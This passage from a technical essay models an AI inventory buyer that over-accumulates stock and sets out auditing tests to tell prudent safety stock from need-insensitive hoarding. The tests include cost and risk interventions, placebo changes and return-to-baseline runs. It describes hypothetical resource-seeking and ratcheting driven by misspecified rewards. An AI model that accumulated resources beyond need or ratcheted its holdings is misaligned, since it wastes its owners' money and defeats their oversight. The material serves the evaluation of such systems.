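variance of stock on order ≈ μ × q × [L + (c²/q − 1) × M].

Here μ is average daily demand, q is the order quantity, L is the average lead time, and c measures how irregularly customers arrive, with c² equal to 1 for Poisson demand. M is the average of the shorter of two independently drawn lead times, and it falls as lead times become more variable around the same average. If c² and q are both 1, the term containing M disappears, which is the result Song and Zipkin describe. If c² is larger than q, more variable lead times reduce the variance of stock on order, so a prudent buyer with a high critical ratio should hold less stock.

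The warehouse orders one unit at a time, so q is 1. Its daily demand has a variance of 900, nine times the average of 100, so c² is about 9. If each unit's lead time is drawn independently from a gamma distribution, the formula gives a safety stock of about 140 units when the standard deviation of lead time is 2 days and about 131 when it is 4. With deliveries in sequence, the normal formula gave 361 and 674. At the same critical ratio of 0.95, raising the standard deviation from 2 days to 4 should therefore nearly double safety stock in the warehouse with sequential deliveries and slightly reduce it in the one with independent lead times.

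The usual effect returns when orders are larger. If the warehouse ordered in lots of 100 units that travelled together, the standard deviation of stock on order would be 90 units with fixed lead times, about 135 if the lead-time standard deviation were 2 days, and about 168 if it were 4 days. Song and Zipkin likewise find that lead-time variance can do significant harm when lots are larger.

Overtaking is plausible when orders go to several suppliers or travel by different routes, and Ang and colleagues give online ordering as an example. It also occurs in any simulation that draws a separate lead time for each order without forcing orders to arrive in sequence. When orders can overtake one another, neither a fixed target nor a fixed reorder point and order quantity is the best kind of policy. According to Ang and colleagues, the form of the best policy is still unknown, so a capable buyer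 might reasonably have no stable target to measure.

### Longer lead times when future costs count for less

An extreme example shows how discounting can produce the exception that Song found for Poisson demand, in which a stochastically longer lead time lowers the target. Suppose that demand is exactly 100 units a day, the critical ratio is 0.95, deliveries take 5 or 20 days with equal probability, and the buyer discounts costs by 1 per cent a day. An order placed today affects costs only after it arrives, so discounting gives the 20-day outcome slightly less weight than the 5-day one, about 46 per cent of the total. The buyer still has to cover the 20-day outcome, so its target is 2,000 units.

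If the slow deliveries took 500 days, the lead time would be stochastically longer. But costs 500 days away count for almost nothing at that discount rate, so the slow outcome would carry less than 1 per cent of the weight. The 5-day outcome alone would then carry more than the required 95 per cent, and the target would fall to 500 units. Real changes in delivery times are much milder than this, and Song's well-behaved families of lead times include many that a tester would choose. The exception is most likely to matter when a very long but unlikely delay becomes even longer.

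### When safety stock rises with holding cost

A higher holding cost can raise safety stock when the buyer has to meet a fixed fill rate. Take the product with weekly demand of 2,500 units again, and suppose the buyer must meet 98 per cent of demand from stock. The buyer sets its order quantity with the economic order quantity formula, √(2KD/h), where K is the fixed cost of an order, D is the demand rate and h is the holding cost. If h quadruples, the order quantity halves, from 10,000 to 5,000.

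The buyer is allowed an average shortage of 2 per cent of each order, which is 200 units per cycle before the change and 100 after it. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 707, limiting the average shortage to 200 units requires about 183 units of safety stock, and limiting it to 100 requires about 499. The cycle service level rises from about 60 per cent to 76 per cent.

| Quantity, in units | Original holding cost | Quadrupled holding cost |
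|---|---|---|
| Order quantity | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety stock | 183 | 499 |
| Reorder point | 5,183 | 5,499 |
| Order-up-to level | 15,183 | 10,499 |
| Average stock | 5,183 | 2,999 |

Smaller orders double the number of cycles, and so the number of times stock can run out. Each cycle therefore has to be safer to keep the same fill rate. Safety stock nearly triples, which looks like the opposite of prudence to anyone who sees only that figure. But average stock, which is half an order plus the safety stock, falls by about 42 per cent, and the order-up-to level falls by about 31 per cent. The buyer has responded to the higher holding cost by ordering less at a time, which was the cheapest way to cut its stock.

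This doesn't contradict the proof that both the reorder point and the order-up-to level fall as holding cost rises. The proof applies to buyers that can accept more shortages when stock becomes more expensive, whereas this one has to meet 98 per cent of demand whatever the cost. If its order quantity were also fixed, for instance because the supplier delivers only full lorries, neither its reorder point nor its average stock would change with holding cost.

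### Capacity limits and minimum orders

A buyer may also be unable to change its stock when it wants to. Aviv and Federgruen, in *Stochastic Inventory Models with Limited Production Capacity and Periodically Varying Parameters*, prove that a modified base-stock policy is optimal when deliveries in each period are limited. The buyer orders up to its target if the limit allows and otherwise orders as much as it can. If the warehouse's supplier could provide at most 110 units a day, a buyer that raised its target by 313 units would have only 10 spare units a day to add to its stock. The increase would take about a month, and an auditor who checked after a week would see less than a quarter of it. Aviv and Federgruen also let demand, capacity and costs vary over a repeating cycle, so the best target can change with the season even when nobody has intervened.

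Minimum order sizes hide small adjustments. If the supplier accepted only orders of 600 units or more, a buyer that wanted 74 fewer units of safety stock could keep ordering 600 at a time and place each order less than a day later. The change would appear only in the timing of its orders or in stock levels averaged over many cycles.

### Conditions to check before predicting a sign

The predictions below assume that customers wait when stock runs out and that the buyer can order what it wants. For a buyer that orders in batches, the target is the order-up-to level.

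| Change | Predicted effect on the target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Demand becomes more variable around the same average | Rises | The critical ratio is above the height at which the old and new distributions of lead-time demand cross |
| Lead time becomes more variable around the same average | Rises | The critical ratio is above that height, and orders arrive in sequence |
| Lead time becomes stochastically longer | Rises or stays the same | The buyer minimises average cost, or discounts but faces lead times from one of Song's well-behaved families |
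| Holding cost rises | Falls or stays the same | The buyer weighs holding costs against shortage costs and has no fixed service level or fill rate to meet |
| Risk rises at a higher holding cost | Rises by less than at the lower holding cost | The added risk moves every value of lead-time demand away from the average by the same factor |

Of these conditions, only the height of the crossing takes much calculation. Chopra and colleagues recommend plotting the cumulative distribution of lead-time demand before and after the change and finding where the curves meet. An auditor can do this with real delivery records. For the warehouse, with gamma-distributed lead times and orders that arrive in sequence, doubling the standard deviation from 2 days to 4 gives a crossing at about 0.59. The warehouse's critical ratio is 0.95, far above the crossing, so the holding cost would have to rise from 1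 to about 13 before a prudent buyer responded to more erratic deliveries by lowering its target.

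## How different kinds of over-accumulation respond to the same changes

Suppose the warehouse's AI buyer has a stock target of 1,407 units instead of the prudent 1,261, which gives it about 507 units of safety stock instead of 361. At least five simple models of over-accumulation can produce this target, but they predict different stock levels when demand, deliveries or the holding cost change. As before, the numbers are illustrative calculations that use a normal approximation and assume that orders arrive in sequence, customers wait when stock runs out and the buyer knows about each change.

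### Five models of excess stock

The simplest model is capacity filling, in which the buyer orders until stock on hand and on order reaches the largest total its owner allows. In this case, that limit would have to be 1,407 units.

A buyer with a fixed surplus calculates the prudent target correctly and then adds a constant, B, of 146 units. The constant might come from a forgotten minimum-stock setting or from a forecast that always overstates lead-time demand by the same amount.

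A buyer may also value stock for its own sake. If its objective includes a reward of λ (lambda) per unit held per day, a unit that costs h per day to keep has a net cost of only h − λ. The best target then covers demand with probability p/(p + h − λ). With λ at 0.8, this probability is 19/19.2, or about 0.990, so z is 2.31 and safety stock is 507.

In the last two models, the buyer misjudges one of the costs. A buyer that underweights holding cost acts as if it were w × h, where w is less than 1, and a buyer that exaggerates shortage cost acts as if it were k × p, where k is greater than 1. The critical ratio is the same whether w is 1/5 (19/19.2) or k is 5 (95/96).

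Economists have used similar terms to describe human buyers. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, prove that an extra penalty for each unit short always raises the order, which corresponds to an exaggerated shortage cost. An extra penalty for each unit left over always lowers it, which corresponds to a negative λ.

### How these errors could enter an objective

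Designers usually build a learning system's reward from separate terms, any of which can be missing or have the wrong weight. The reward in *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a benchmark for inventory methods, has seven terms: sales revenue, purchasing, holding, holding in transit, operating cost, shortages and fixed ordering charges. If someone dropped the holding term but kept the one for goods in transit, the reward would still appear to charge for stock, but the charge would not restrain the target. Every unit the warehouse sells spends nine days in transit on average, so about 900 units are in transit whatever the target is.

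Even in large deployments, how to weight the terms is a matter of judgement. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that by October 2025 was replenishing every product Alibaba sells on its Tmall retail platform, covering over a million product-warehouse combinations. According to the paper, both costs are difficult to quantify in practice, especially because a shop that has run out can't observe the demand it missed. Alibaba therefore trains its policies on an adjustable weighting of two measures: the share of days that end in a stockout, and turnover time, which is average stock divided by average sales. Weighting turnover time too lightly would have much the same effect as underweighting the holding cost. A rise in actual storage costs would not affect such a policy until someone changed the weight.

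Placing a value on held stock can be legitimate. If the purchase price were rising by 0.8 a day, each day of holding a unit would save 0.8 on its replacement, and a prudent buyer would act exactly like the buyer with λ at 0.8. Maggiar and colleagues credit their learner with the purchase cost of any stock left at the end of a training run, so that useful goods are not counted as worthless. If that credit were too high by 5 per unit, and holding a unit cost 1 a day, the learner could profit by buying as much as possible in the last few days of the run.

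Some rewards for holding stock do not change the best policy. De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022), in *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, trained a buyer of perishable goods with potential-based shaping, which adds a guiding reward based on changes in the system's state. Suppose this reward adds 0.8 whenever stock rises by a unit and subtracts 0.8 whenever it falls by one. A unit that spends ten days on the shelf then earns nothing overall, whereas it would earn 8 if λ were 0.8. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general form of the shaping reward as γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over time the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting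 state. Φ must be zero in any state that ends the episode, because otherwise the buyer could keep the bonus for stock still on the shelves.

### Responses to risk and holding cost

The models that change λ, w or k keep the prudent formula, z × √V, but use a larger z. Each extra unit of standard deviation in lead-time demand therefore adds 2.31 units of safety stock rather than 1.645. A fixed surplus does not change the slope, because it adds the same amount of stock whatever the standard deviation.

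For small changes, the responses from the starting point are as follows, in units of safety stock:

| Model | One more unit of demand standard deviation | One more day of lead-time standard deviation | One more unit of holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent buyer | +2.0 | +150 | −101 |
| Capacity filling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed surplus, B = 146 | +2.0 | +150 | −101 |
| Value on stock, λ = 0.8 | +2.8 | +211 | −409 |
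| Holding cost underweighted, w = 1/5 | +2.8 | +211 | −82 |
| Shortage cost exaggerated, k = 5 | +2.8 | +211 | −82 |

Differentiating z × √V with respect to h gives the holding-cost slopes. For the buyer that values stock, the slope is −√V × p / ((p + h − λ)² × φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For the buyer that exaggerates shortages, it is −√V × kp / ((kp + h)² × φ(z)). Both buyers start with the same z, but the slope is five times as steep for the buyer that values stock.

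An auditor would normally make larger changes, which give these safety stocks:

| Model | Baseline | Demand standard deviation doubles to 60 | Lead-time standard deviation doubles to 4 days | Holding cost doubles to 2 | No variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent buyer | 361 | 443 | 674 | 287 | 0 |
| Capacity filling | 507 | 507 | 507 | 507 | 507 |
| Fixed surplus, B = 146 | 507 | 589 | 820 | 433 | 146 |
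| Value on stock, λ = 0.8 | 507 | 622 | 948 | 342 | 0 |
| Holding cost underweighted, w = 1/5 | 507 | 622 | 948 | 448 | 0 |
| Shortage cost exaggerated, k = 5 | 507 | 622 | 948 | 448 | 0 |

Of the five kinds, only capacity filling fails a test of signs. The other four raise the target when either risk grows and lower it when holding becomes more expensive, as a prudent buyer would. They also pass the test of interaction, because all four respond less to risk when the holding cost is higher. For instance, when the lead-time standard deviation doubles, the buyer with λ = 0.8 adds about 441 units if h = 1 and about 297 if h = 2.

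Proportional changes in safety stock are more informative. Doubling the holding cost multiplies safety stock by about 0.67 with λ at 0.8, 0.88 with a fivefold shortage cost, and 0.80 for a prudent buyer, and these multipliers are the same at every level of risk. With a fixed surplus, the multiplier rises from 0.85 at the baseline to 0.90 if lead times become certain, because the fixed 146 units then make up a larger share of the total.

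### A buyer that values stock can look the most prudent

When holding cost doubles, the prudent buyer cuts its stock by 74 units and the buyer with an exaggerated shortage cost cuts its stock by 59. The buyer that values stock for its own sake cuts its stock by 165. An auditor who took a strong response to holding cost as a sign of prudence would mistake this last buyer for the most prudent.

This is because λ is subtracted from the holding cost rather than multiplied by it. When h is 1, the buyer with λ at 0.8 acts as if holding a unit cost 0.2. When h doubles to 2, it acts as if the cost were 1.2, a sixfold rise. The buyer that counts only a fifth of the holding cost acts as if the cost had doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4.

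Higher holding costs also make the value on stock matter less. If h rose to 4, a prudent buyer would hold 206 units of safety stock and a buyer with λ at 0.8 would hold 233, so the latter's excess would shrink from 146 units to 27. The buyer with a fivefold shortage cost would hold 383, so its excess would grow from 146 to 177. A single change in holding cost therefore distinguishes a constant value on stock from a proportional error in costs, even though the two start with the same target. If the value on stock were always four fifths of the holding cost, it would be the same as an underweighted holding cost.

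Neither of these cost errors explains how people order stock. Schweitzer and Cachon asked 34 business students to stock a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. Exaggerating the cost of a shortage or placing a value on leftovers would raise both orders. Students who valued each leftover unit at 2 francs, for example, would order 270 and 90. In the two experiments, however, people ordered too few of the high-profit products and too many of the low-profit ones. This fits a tendency to start from average demand and adjust too little, which would produce excess stock only where the critical ratio is low.

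### When the value on stock reaches the holding cost

The target rises slowly at first as λ approaches h. With h at 1, safety stock is 561 units when λ is 0.9, 719 when it is 0.99 and about 850 when it is 0.999. Very high demand is so rare on a bell curve that a modest amount of extra stock covers most of what remains.

An extra unit saves p if somebody needs it and costs h − λ if nobody does. When λ = h, an unneeded unit costs nothing. If demand follows a bell curve, there is always some chance that another unit will be needed, so no finite target is optimal and the buyer stocks to capacity. When λ is greater than h, each idle unit earns a profit of λ − h every day.

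Until holding cost (h) rises above λ, such a buyer behaves like one with a simple rule to fill the warehouse. With λ at 1.5, it would fill the warehouse when h was 1 or 1.4, but its safety stock would drop to about 427 if h rose to 2. If stock stays the same after a small increase in holding cost, the buyer could therefore have either a rule or a strong preference. A large enough increase can distinguish them.

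Leaving out the holding cost also removes the charge for idle stock, but then raising h has no effect. Maggiar and colleagues, for example, do not discount future rewards in training, so an idle unit costs only its holding cost. If the learner did discount by 1 per cent a day and a unit cost 20 to buy, money tied up in stock would cost it about 0.2 per unit per day, even with no holding term in the reward. The learner's safety stock would then be close to 507 and would respond normally to risk, but it would not change if storage costs doubled.

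### What remains when all variance is removed

With no variance, any unit above a target of 900 is certain to stay idle. That unit costs h to the prudent buyer, w × h to the buyer that underweights holding cost, and h − λ to the buyer that values stock. As long as that cost is above zero, the buyer should hold no safety stock. Exaggerating the shortage cost p fivefold or a hundredfold leaves the target at 900, because there are no shortages to prevent.

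A buyer with a fixed surplus, however, keeps its 146 extra units and has a target of 1,046. Capacity filling leaves the target at 1,407. Excess remains in only these two of the five models, apart from the extreme case where λ exceeds h and the buyer fills the warehouse anyway. If λ equals h, or if the holding cost is missing and the buyer does not discount, all targets from 900 upwards are equally good. A learned policy might then settle on any of them, depending on chance variation in training.

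Removing only the lead-time variance is a weaker version of the same test. The standard deviation of lead-time demand falls to 90 units, and safety stock falls to 148 for the prudent buyer, 208 for the three buyers with larger z and 294 for the one with the fixed surplus. At high risk, however, the fixed surplus gives less stock than a larger z does.

### Why orders cannot separate the two cost errors

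An exaggerated shortage cost and an underweighted holding cost have identical rows in both tables, and this is true for any demand distribution. Let X be lead-time demand. The average cost per day of a target S is

C(S) = h × E[units left over] + p × E[units short],

where E means the average over all possible values of X. Suppose a buyer multiplies p by k. Its cost is then

h × E[units left over] + kp × E[units short] = k × { (h/k) × E[units left over] + p × E[units short] }.

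The expression in braces is the cost for a buyer that uses the correct p but divides h by k. Multiplying a cost by a positive constant doesn't change which target minimises it, so both buyers choose the same S. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of X, so the result holds after any change in the variability of demand or deliveries. It also holds after any change in h, provided that k stays the same. The two buyers therefore can't be distinguished by their stock targets, however many are observed.

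Errors in the costs of leftovers and stockouts can cancel out. *Reference dependence in multilocation newsvendor models* adds psychological costs for both to the newsvendor model. If the warehouse's buyer added 1 to the cost of an idle unit and 19 to the cost of a missing one, the critical ratio would still be 0.95, so the target would match the prudent one.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general limit on learning a reward from behaviour. Even complete knowledge of the best actions does not identify a single reward, because many rewards have the same best actions. They suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. In the warehouse, new conditions do distinguish a fixed surplus or a value on stock from an error in the cost ratio, but none of them reveals the common scale of p and h.

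*Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) shows how much this kind of ambiguity can matter. It analyses how much operating-room time a hospital reserved for 258 heart operations. If the hospital's forecasts were unbiased, its reservations implied that idle time cost roughly 60 per cent more than running over schedule. But if it underestimated durations by 20 per cent, as earlier research suggested, the same reservations implied that idle time cost only half as much as running over. Olivares and colleagues note that a constant bias can be separated from a constant cost ratio only when uncertainty varies from case to case. In the warehouse, the bias corresponds to B and the cost ratio to z, which is why doubling the lead-time variability gives 820 units in one model and 948 in the other.

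A third cost can distinguish an inflated shortage cost, p, from a deflated holding cost, h. If the warehouse paid a fixed charge for each order, a buyer that counted only a fifth of the holding cost would order batches about 2.2 times as large under the standard formula, √(2KD/h). Exaggerating the shortage cost would leave batch sizes almost unchanged. This test works only if the buyer weighs the fixed charge correctly. A buyer that exaggerated both the fixed charge and the shortage cost fivefold would order exactly like one that counted only a fifth of the holding cost. If the auditor can't assume the fixed charge is weighed correctly, they have to look inside the objective or find outside evidence of one of the costs.

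### Which models are need-insensitive

Capacity filling is entirely need-insensitive accumulation, because neither risk nor holding cost affects the target. When a buyer adds a fixed surplus, only that surplus is need-insensitive. The other 361 units are ordinary precaution, and a surplus of only 10 units would be little cause for concern.

A buyer that underweights holding cost or exaggerates shortage cost holds too much stock, but the stock still protects against a risk and shrinks when that risk does. Correcting the mistaken cost would make the buyer prudent. A buyer that leaves out holding cost entirely is a mixed case. If discounting or some other charge keeps its target finite, its stock still rises and falls with risk, but stays high however expensive storage becomes.

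Over-accumulation caused by a value on stock is the hardest kind to classify. When that value is below the holding cost h, the buyer wants stock for its own sake, which is the motive that worries people about AI systems gathering resources. Yet its stock disappears when there is no risk and falls sharply when holding becomes more expensive, so it is not need-insensitive by the behavioural definition. When the value is above h, the same motive leads the buyer to fill the warehouse. The difference between the two cases may be a few pence a day in storage costs, so a buyer that passes every test at today's holding cost could start hoarding if storage became cheaper.

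A weak response to risk can come from how the objective counts shortages, without any surplus or value placed on stock. Alibaba's stockout rate counts days on which a product runs out, not the number of units short. With this kind of measure, the best target S satisfies A × f(S) = F(S), where f(S) is the probability density of lead-time demand at S and A reflects the weight on stockouts. If A is set to give the warehouse its usual 361 units of safety stock, doubling the lead-time standard deviation raises the best safety stock to about 514 units, not 674. When demand is more spread out, one more unit prevents fewer stockouts, and making a large shortage smaller does not improve the measure. An auditor who assumed a cost per missing unit would conclude that this buyer underreacts to risk, even though its response is optimal for its objective.

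## Designing the interventions

The predictions so far assume that the buyer knows about every change. A tester has to ensure that it does, and how to do this depends on where the change enters the system. Doubling the holding cost in a solver's settings, in the reward that trains a policy, or on a storage company's invoice would be three different experiments.

### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | Access needed | Question it answers |
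|---|---|---|
| Alter the inputs of a frozen policy (one whose training has ended) | Permission to query the policy | Does the policy use this information? |
| Alter a simulated world | A simulator that can run the policy for months | Does the policy notice a change in risk and act on it? |
| Retrain under altered costs | Training code, data and computing power | Do the objective and the training process produce prudent policies? |
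| Randomise costs or supply terms in live operation | Authority over real charges, contracts and deliveries | Does the whole purchasing system respond, including its rounding rules and human overrides? |

The quickest intervention is to change the policy's inputs. Maggiar and colleagues gave a trained policy different starting stocks for the same product at the same moment and recorded how many units it ordered each time. A tester can vary a holding cost or a sales history in the same way, as long as the inputs agree with one another. If one input indicates erratic deliveries but the delivery record shows every order arriving on day nine, the combination may never have appeared in training.

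In an altered world, the tester changes demand or deliveries without telling the buyer, which has to infer the change from what it sells and receives. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that replays a retailer's records. It assumes that demand, prices and lead times don't depend on the buyer's orders, so any policy can run against the same history, and a tester could edit the delivery dates in it. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) adds a learned model of deliveries and checks the result against a live trial. The change in stock measured in the real supply chain fell within the simulator's confidence interval. That is only one trial and one outcome, but it gives some reason to trust a simulated test.

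Retraining tests how an objective shapes policies in general, but the policy now placing orders could still behave differently. Because training runs can produce different policies, a tester should train several at each cost.

### Policies that never see the holding cost

A frozen policy is a fixed rule for turning inputs into orders. If holding cost is not one of the inputs, the policy will place the same order whether a day's storage costs 1 or 100, because a higher storage bill doesn't change the sales or delivery data it receives. Changing the holding cost in a live trial would fail for the same reason unless someone retrained or adjusted the policy.

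The policy in *Deep Inventory Management* uses histories of demand, lead times, selling prices and purchase prices. Its reward is sales revenue minus purchase spending, with later amounts discounted and no separate charge for storage.

In this reward, only the discount makes idle stock expensive. A tester could raise the discount rate and retrain, but that would also reduce the weight of distant costs, and Song showed that this can change how the best target responds to lead times. Adding a storage charge to the reward and retraining avoids this problem. Maggiar and colleagues trained their policy on 40,000 simulated products with different holding costs, and it takes the holding cost as an input, so a tester can change that cost without retraining.

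### Making demand more variable around the same average

A gamma distribution is a convenient choice for simulated demand because it never goes below zero. A bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 60 would produce negative demand on about one day in twenty. The gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale. Its mean is shape × scale and its variance is shape × scale², so

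shape = (mean / standard deviation)² and scale = variance / mean.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily demand, baseline | 100 | 30 | 11.11 | 9 |
| Daily demand, more variable | 100 | 60 | 2.78 | 36 |
| Lead time in days, baseline | 9 | 2 | 20.25 | 0.44 |
| Lead time in days, more variable | 9 | 4 | 5.06 | 1.78 |

The buyer sees only a sample from the demand distribution. If it looks back over 32 days and demand has a standard deviation of 60, the sample average will typically differ from the intended average of 100 by about 11 units. Over a nine-day lead time, this shifts expected demand by about 95 units, more than the 82 units that the extra variability should add to the target. The tester should therefore generate many histories and keep those whose average and standard deviation are close to the intended values.

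Stockouts can also spoil the manipulation. If customers go elsewhere when the shelves are empty, the sales record leaves out unmet demand. With 150 units on the shelf each morning, average sales would be about 99 a day when the standard deviation of demand is 30 but only about 91 when it is 60. A buyer that saw only sales would mistake this for a fall in demand. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the buyer all demand, including unmet demand. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from the number of people who viewed a product's web page while it was out of stock.

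### Making lead times more variable around the same average

A simulator that works in whole days has to round lead times. Rounding to the nearest day keeps the average at about nine days, whereas always rounding up would add about half a day, or 50 units of expected demand.

Keeping deliveries in sequence is harder. Madeka and colleagues let later orders overtake earlier ones, but if the warehouse's lead times were independent in this way, their variance would have almost no effect on the target. Holding each order back until all earlier ones have arrived keeps deliveries in sequence but raises the average lead time. For example, the warehouse might order daily from a supplier whose lead time is equally likely to be 7 or 11 days, then switch to one whose lead time is equally likely to be 5 or 13 days. Both suppliers average 9 days, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 days. After the simulator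 holds orders back, the averages are 10.1 and 12.0 days and the standard deviations are only 1.2 and 1.4, so the switch mostly changes the average instead of the variability the tester meant to change.

A better method is to draw a number each morning and deliver every outstanding order at least that many days old. Orders then arrive in the sequence they were placed, and the tester can choose the draw's probabilities to produce either of the gamma lead times in the table.

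### Changing only the holding cost

An intervention that raises the holding cost should leave the purchase price and storage capacity unchanged. In the lost-sales model that Maggiar and colleagues use, a missed sale costs the selling price minus the purchase price, plus a penalty for lost goodwill. If a unit sells for 30, costs 15 and carries a penalty of 4, the shortage cost is 19. Increasing the purchase price to 20 would raise the holding cost by tying up more money in each unit, but it would also lower the shortage cost to 14. Reducing storage space would lower stock too, but only because the buyer had nowhere to put it. A daily charge on each unit in stock changes only the holding cost, h.

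### Stated and experienced conditions

A language model might be told in its instructions that deliveries take nine days when they actually take thirteen. Baek and colleagues include this kind of mismatch in their benchmark by giving each buyer a promised lead time that may differ from the real one. In their most difficult setting, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. This is a good test of whether a buyer detects supply problems, but a quarter of all orders never arrive, so average supply falls along with reliability. The setting therefore can't show how a buyer responds to variance alone.

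When a buyer has two sources for the same fact, a tester can vary them separately. If the standard deviation of lead time doubles in only the instructions or only the deliveries, the prudent safety stock could be anywhere between 361 and 674 units, depending on how much reason the buyer has to trust the instructions over its own records. The two sources should therefore agree in the main test. Separate runs in which they disagree can then show which one the buyer acts on. These extra runs are unnecessary for a solver that reads all its parameters from a settings file or a policy that learns about lead times only from deliveries.

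### A full design for the warehouse

The main part of the design combines two levels of demand variability, two levels of lead-time variability and three holding costs, which makes twelve cells. Under the normal approximation, the prudent safety stocks are:

| Standard deviation of daily demand | Standard deviation of lead time | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 days | 427 | 361 | 287 |
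| 60 | 2 days | 524 | 443 | 352 |
| 30 | 4 days | 799 | 674 | 537 |
| 60 | 4 days | 855 | 721 | 574 |

Halving the holding cost, h, is worth the extra cells because it can reveal a buyer that values stock for its own sake. If that buyer values each unit at 0.8 per day, it keeps a finite target when h is 1 or 2 but fills the warehouse when h is 0.5.

Changing the variability of demand and lead times together tests whether the optimiser combines the two risks correctly, which changing one at a time can't. Doubling the standard deviation of demand should add 82 units of safety stock when lead times vary by 2 days but only 47 when they vary by 4, because the variances from the two risks are summed before taking the square root. An optimiser that had learned a separate adjustment for each risk would add 82 units in both cases.

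The largest prudent target in the table is 1,755 units. If the warehouse's limit on stock on hand and on order were lower than this, a prudent buyer would reach the limit in the riskiest cells and look like a buyer that fills whatever space it has. A limit of 3,000 units leaves plenty of room.

Two more cells serve as anchors, because a prudent buyer should hold no safety stock in either of them. In one, demand is exactly 100 units every day and every delivery takes exactly nine days. In the other, the variability is at its baseline but h is 19, the same as the shortage cost. A fixed surplus would show up in both anchor cells. A fivefold exaggeration of the shortage cost would show up only when h is 19, as about 212 units of safety stock. (With the gamma lead times, the prudent target in the expensive cell is about 883, because lead-time demand is slightly skewed.)

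The design also needs placebos, which are changes that a prudent buyer should ignore:

- replacing one meaningless product code with another;
- giving the same facts in a different order;
- multiplying every price and cost by ten;
- raising the storage limit from 3,000 units to 4,000.

If changing the product code moves the target as much as doubling the holding cost does, the apparent response to holding cost is little evidence that the optimiser is sensitive to that cost. Changing the storage limit is a placebo only for a buyer that isn't near the limit. A buyer that fills whatever capacity it has would raise its target by 1,000 units.

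The tester should run the cells in random order and reshuffle them for each repetition. Otherwise, a seasonal change or a software update might coincide with the riskiest cells. The tester should also reset any memory between cells. The language-model buyer that Baek and colleagues built makes each decision in a fresh session but can leave itself notes, such as a reminder that demand has shifted, so a tester would have to erase those too. Baek and colleagues also fix all demands and lead times in advance, so every buyer faces the same luck. A tester can do the same across cells by giving each day the same rank in both demand distributions, so that a day in the busiest tenth at one level of variability is also in the busiest tenth at the other.

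### Returning to the baseline

The test should restore the original conditions after making them worse, because otherwise a buyer that raises its stock when risk rises but never lowers it again would pass. The tester runs the baseline, doubles the standard deviation of lead time, and then restores the baseline without erasing the buyer's memory. A prudent buyer's target stock should go from 1,261 to 1,574 and back to 1,261, while a buyer that never lowers its target would stay at 1,574. A second copy of the buyer should stay at the baseline throughout, to show whether targets drift upwards without any change in risk.

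A slow return may be reasonable, because the volatile period stays in the buyer's records for a while and a supplier that has been erratic once may well be erratic again. To distinguish slow learning from ratcheting, the tester can run the test in the other direction, from the baseline to perfectly regular deliveries and back. A slow learner will lag on the way down to 1,048 units and again on the way up, while a ratcheting buyer won't go down at all.

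Stock also takes time to fall after the target drops, because units leave only when customers buy them. The warehouse would sell a surplus of 313 units in about three days, but a shop selling five a day would need two months.

### How long to run and how far to go

After changing the conditions, the tester has to wait to measure until the buyer's history covers only the new conditions and the orders placed under the old ones have arrived. A reasonable rule is to wait for the length of the history window plus several average lead times. With a window of 32 days and four lead times of nine days each, the wait is 68 days. If the standard deviation of demand rose from 30 to 60 and the tester measured after only 16 days, half of the buyer's history would still come from the old conditions, and the standard deviation of demand in that history would be about 47 rather than 60.

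Maggiar and colleagues discard only 20 periods before measuring 500, but they fill the policy's 32-period history in advance, so those 20 periods only need to let the stock level settle. A longer run may not help if the policy orders infrequently. With a 32-day history and an order every two weeks, the history holds only two or three deliveries at a time, too few to estimate how much lead times vary. The tester would have to supply the lead-time variability as an input.

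The changes should also stay within the range used to train the policy, because a strange response outside it may only reflect poor extrapolation. Maggiar and colleagues trained their policy on demand whose standard deviation ranged from zero to the size of the mean, so standard deviations of 30 and 60 around a mean of 100 are well within range. Exactly constant demand is at the edge, so a daily standard deviation of 3 units would be safer for the cell with no variance. With fixed lead times, a prudent safety stock would then be only about 15 units.

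A holding cost of 19 may be far outside the range in the policy's training data, and even moderate values can form unusual combinations. Holding costs usually depend on how much space a product takes up, as Maggiar and colleagues point out, so training data from real products may include few small items that are expensive to store. The tester should look for products in the training data that resemble each cell, and give less weight to cells that have none.

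### Trials at large retailers

Retailers test ordering systems on real stock. Andaz and colleagues ran three A/B tests at a large online retailer, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The learned policies changed average stock by −15.2, +11.1 and +3.3 per cent compared with the existing system. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial at JD.com in September 2025, in which a new model took over ordering for some combinations of product and distribution centre. A 30-day trial in the warehouse would be too short to fill the buyer's history window.

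These trials compared ordering systems and did not vary holding costs or supply terms, but they suggest that a live test is feasible. Doubling the holding cost should reduce the warehouse's average shelf stock by 19 per cent, from about 365 units to 297, a larger change than any Andaz and colleagues measured. Running twelve cells on one product, each with 68 days to settle and 100 days of measurement, would take more than five years, so a live test would have to use fewer cells and spread them across many products.

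Xie and colleagues simulated Alibaba's old algorithm throughout April 2025 and compared it with the new policy's actual results. Under the new policy, stock turned over one day faster for international products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. A tester could similarly ask an AI buyer what it would order if the holding cost doubled, without placing the order. This would not affect customers, but the buyer would also get no feedback from the consequences of its decisions.

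### Products that share space

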